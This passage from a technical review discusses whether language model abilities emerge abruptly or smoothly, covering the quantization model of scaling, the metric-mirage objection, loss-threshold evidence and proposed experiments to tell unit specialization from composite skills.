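Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently used. In their model, the frequency of the $k$th quantum is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If every quantum lowers the loss equally on the examples that use it, the excess loss after $n$ quanta is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The excess loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the number of parameters $N$ if each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters, and as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ in the number of examples $D$ if learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples that use it.

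Setting $\alpha=2\beta-1$ gives exactly the width and data exponents of Ren and colleagues. In both models, the $k$th skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to $k^{-2\beta}$, and the number of examples needed to learn it is inversely proportional to that share. Michaud and colleagues assume a skill is either present or absent, while Ren and colleagues derive the abrupt change from SGD. Ren and colleagues still assume that the target is a sum of separate tasks, so they do not derive the division into skills.

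Michaud and colleagues tested their idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. The label in each subtask was the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stalled and then dropped, while the average loss followed a power law. Three-bit parity is a standard example of a target that takes a long search to learn, so the theory of plateaus would also predict abrupt learning here.

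Language models fit the idea of learning in discrete quanta less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as several quanta contributing to one prediction. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

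A smooth loss curve does not show whether the learning beneath it was gradual or abrupt. Step-like learning of single features can add up to any decreasing curve (*Neural Quadratic Forms*, 2026), so a power law is compatible with hidden steps but is not evidence for them. Finding the steps requires splitting the loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split it by example and by direction in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. They tested this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by the ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit but not the skill of carrying a one, since at most 51% of any group's examples involved a carry. With the split loss, 97% of the examples in one group involved a carry, and 36% of the groups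 had a sudden change after the ordinary loss had flattened.

The method also found groups based on grammar in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that smooth curves can hide sudden changes, at least in small models. But a sudden change along one direction does not prove that the skill itself appeared suddenly, because an opposite change can happen along another direction at the same time. The method does not show whether any units changed roles.

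### The metric objection

Some jumps come from how researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that all-or-nothing scores make smooth progress look like sudden leaps. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and three successively larger models get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If errors are independent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

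"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When the paper scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. Small test sets also made gains look sudden, and with more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

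If the objection holds for a skill, the skill can appear suddenly at a given model size without a specialization event at that size. The underlying probabilities may improve for many reasons, including a long series of earlier specialization events.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared scores on 12 datasets with the loss on the training text. On MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared when they measured the probability of the correct choice. Above that loss, the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities, was also no better than uniform guessing.

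The result weakens the claim that continuous metrics always remove emergence, but the curve has a kink rather than a jump, because performance climbed gradually as the loss fell further below the threshold. Performance on two sets of mathematics problems had a similar threshold, but Du and colleagues tested the continuous metrics only on the exam questions. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike, which suggests that size matters mainly because larger models reach a lower loss.

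More recent evidence on model size differs from the evidence on training time. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-evaluation of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1186 and 4569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. But pooling so many models could have blurred thresholds that differ between them.

Variation between random seeds complicates comparisons between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, so a curve with one run per size could look smooth or abrupt depending on the seed. The survey reports that, in related tests on MMLU, the distribution of results across runs still had two or more peaks under a continuous per-token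 loss. A first-order transition would produce two groups of runs, but other obstacles in training can too.

The clearest jump under a continuous metric occurs during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured how well Pythia models copy repeated text. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the advantage from copying rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats, a factor of about 16,000 in probability. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how steep the rise was, but an all-or-nothing score cannot have caused it. A separate precursor measure was already about ten times its baseline at the earlier checkpoint. The precursor also rose before copying did in the OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 models.

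*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) shows how much the choice of metric can still change when a skill seems to appear. The log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached its threshold. At that midpoint, accuracy was usually only 0–15%. A continuous score can therefore detect progress long before the model can do the task, so an experimenter looking for the cause of a jump should also examine the earlier period.

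### Specialization or the last step of a composite skill

A real jump in skill need not be a specialization event. Copying, for example, relies on induction heads, which need another head in an earlier layer. A precursor that appears before the skill is therefore consistent with a skill made of several parts, which jumps when the last part forms.

Before comparing explanations, it is worth following the advice in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) to use a continuous score, separate easy from hard examples, vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them. If a jump remains, three experiments distinguish the two explanations:

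| Experiment | Specialization of units | Last step of a composite |
|---|---|---|
| Score each part of the skill separately | A part that was missing jumps together with the skill | All parts improve earlier and smoothly, and success follows the product of their reliabilities |
| Remove the training data for the suspected parts | The skill appears at about the same time | The skill appears later or not at all |
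| Track the units or heads that the skill uses | Their overlaps with its features separate just before the jump | Their roles change little at the jump |

For example, if a model gets the three steps of a task right 90%, 80% and 95% of the time, multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 68%. If the measured rate were close to the product of the step rates at every checkpoint, no specialization event would be needed to explain it.

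The prediction for removing data comes from the model of Ren and colleagues, where tasks barely interact, so how long a task takes to learn depends on its own strength and the starting weights. A narrow network is an exception because removing stronger tasks frees units for weaker ones, so the network could learn a skill it otherwise never would. That outcome would be good evidence that skills compete for units, and it would be hard to explain if the removed data taught a necessary part of the skill.

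Both explanations can be true, since the last part of a composite skill may appear when units specialize. In that case, the part to test is the one that improves abruptly, using the overlap measurements and tied-head experiment already described.
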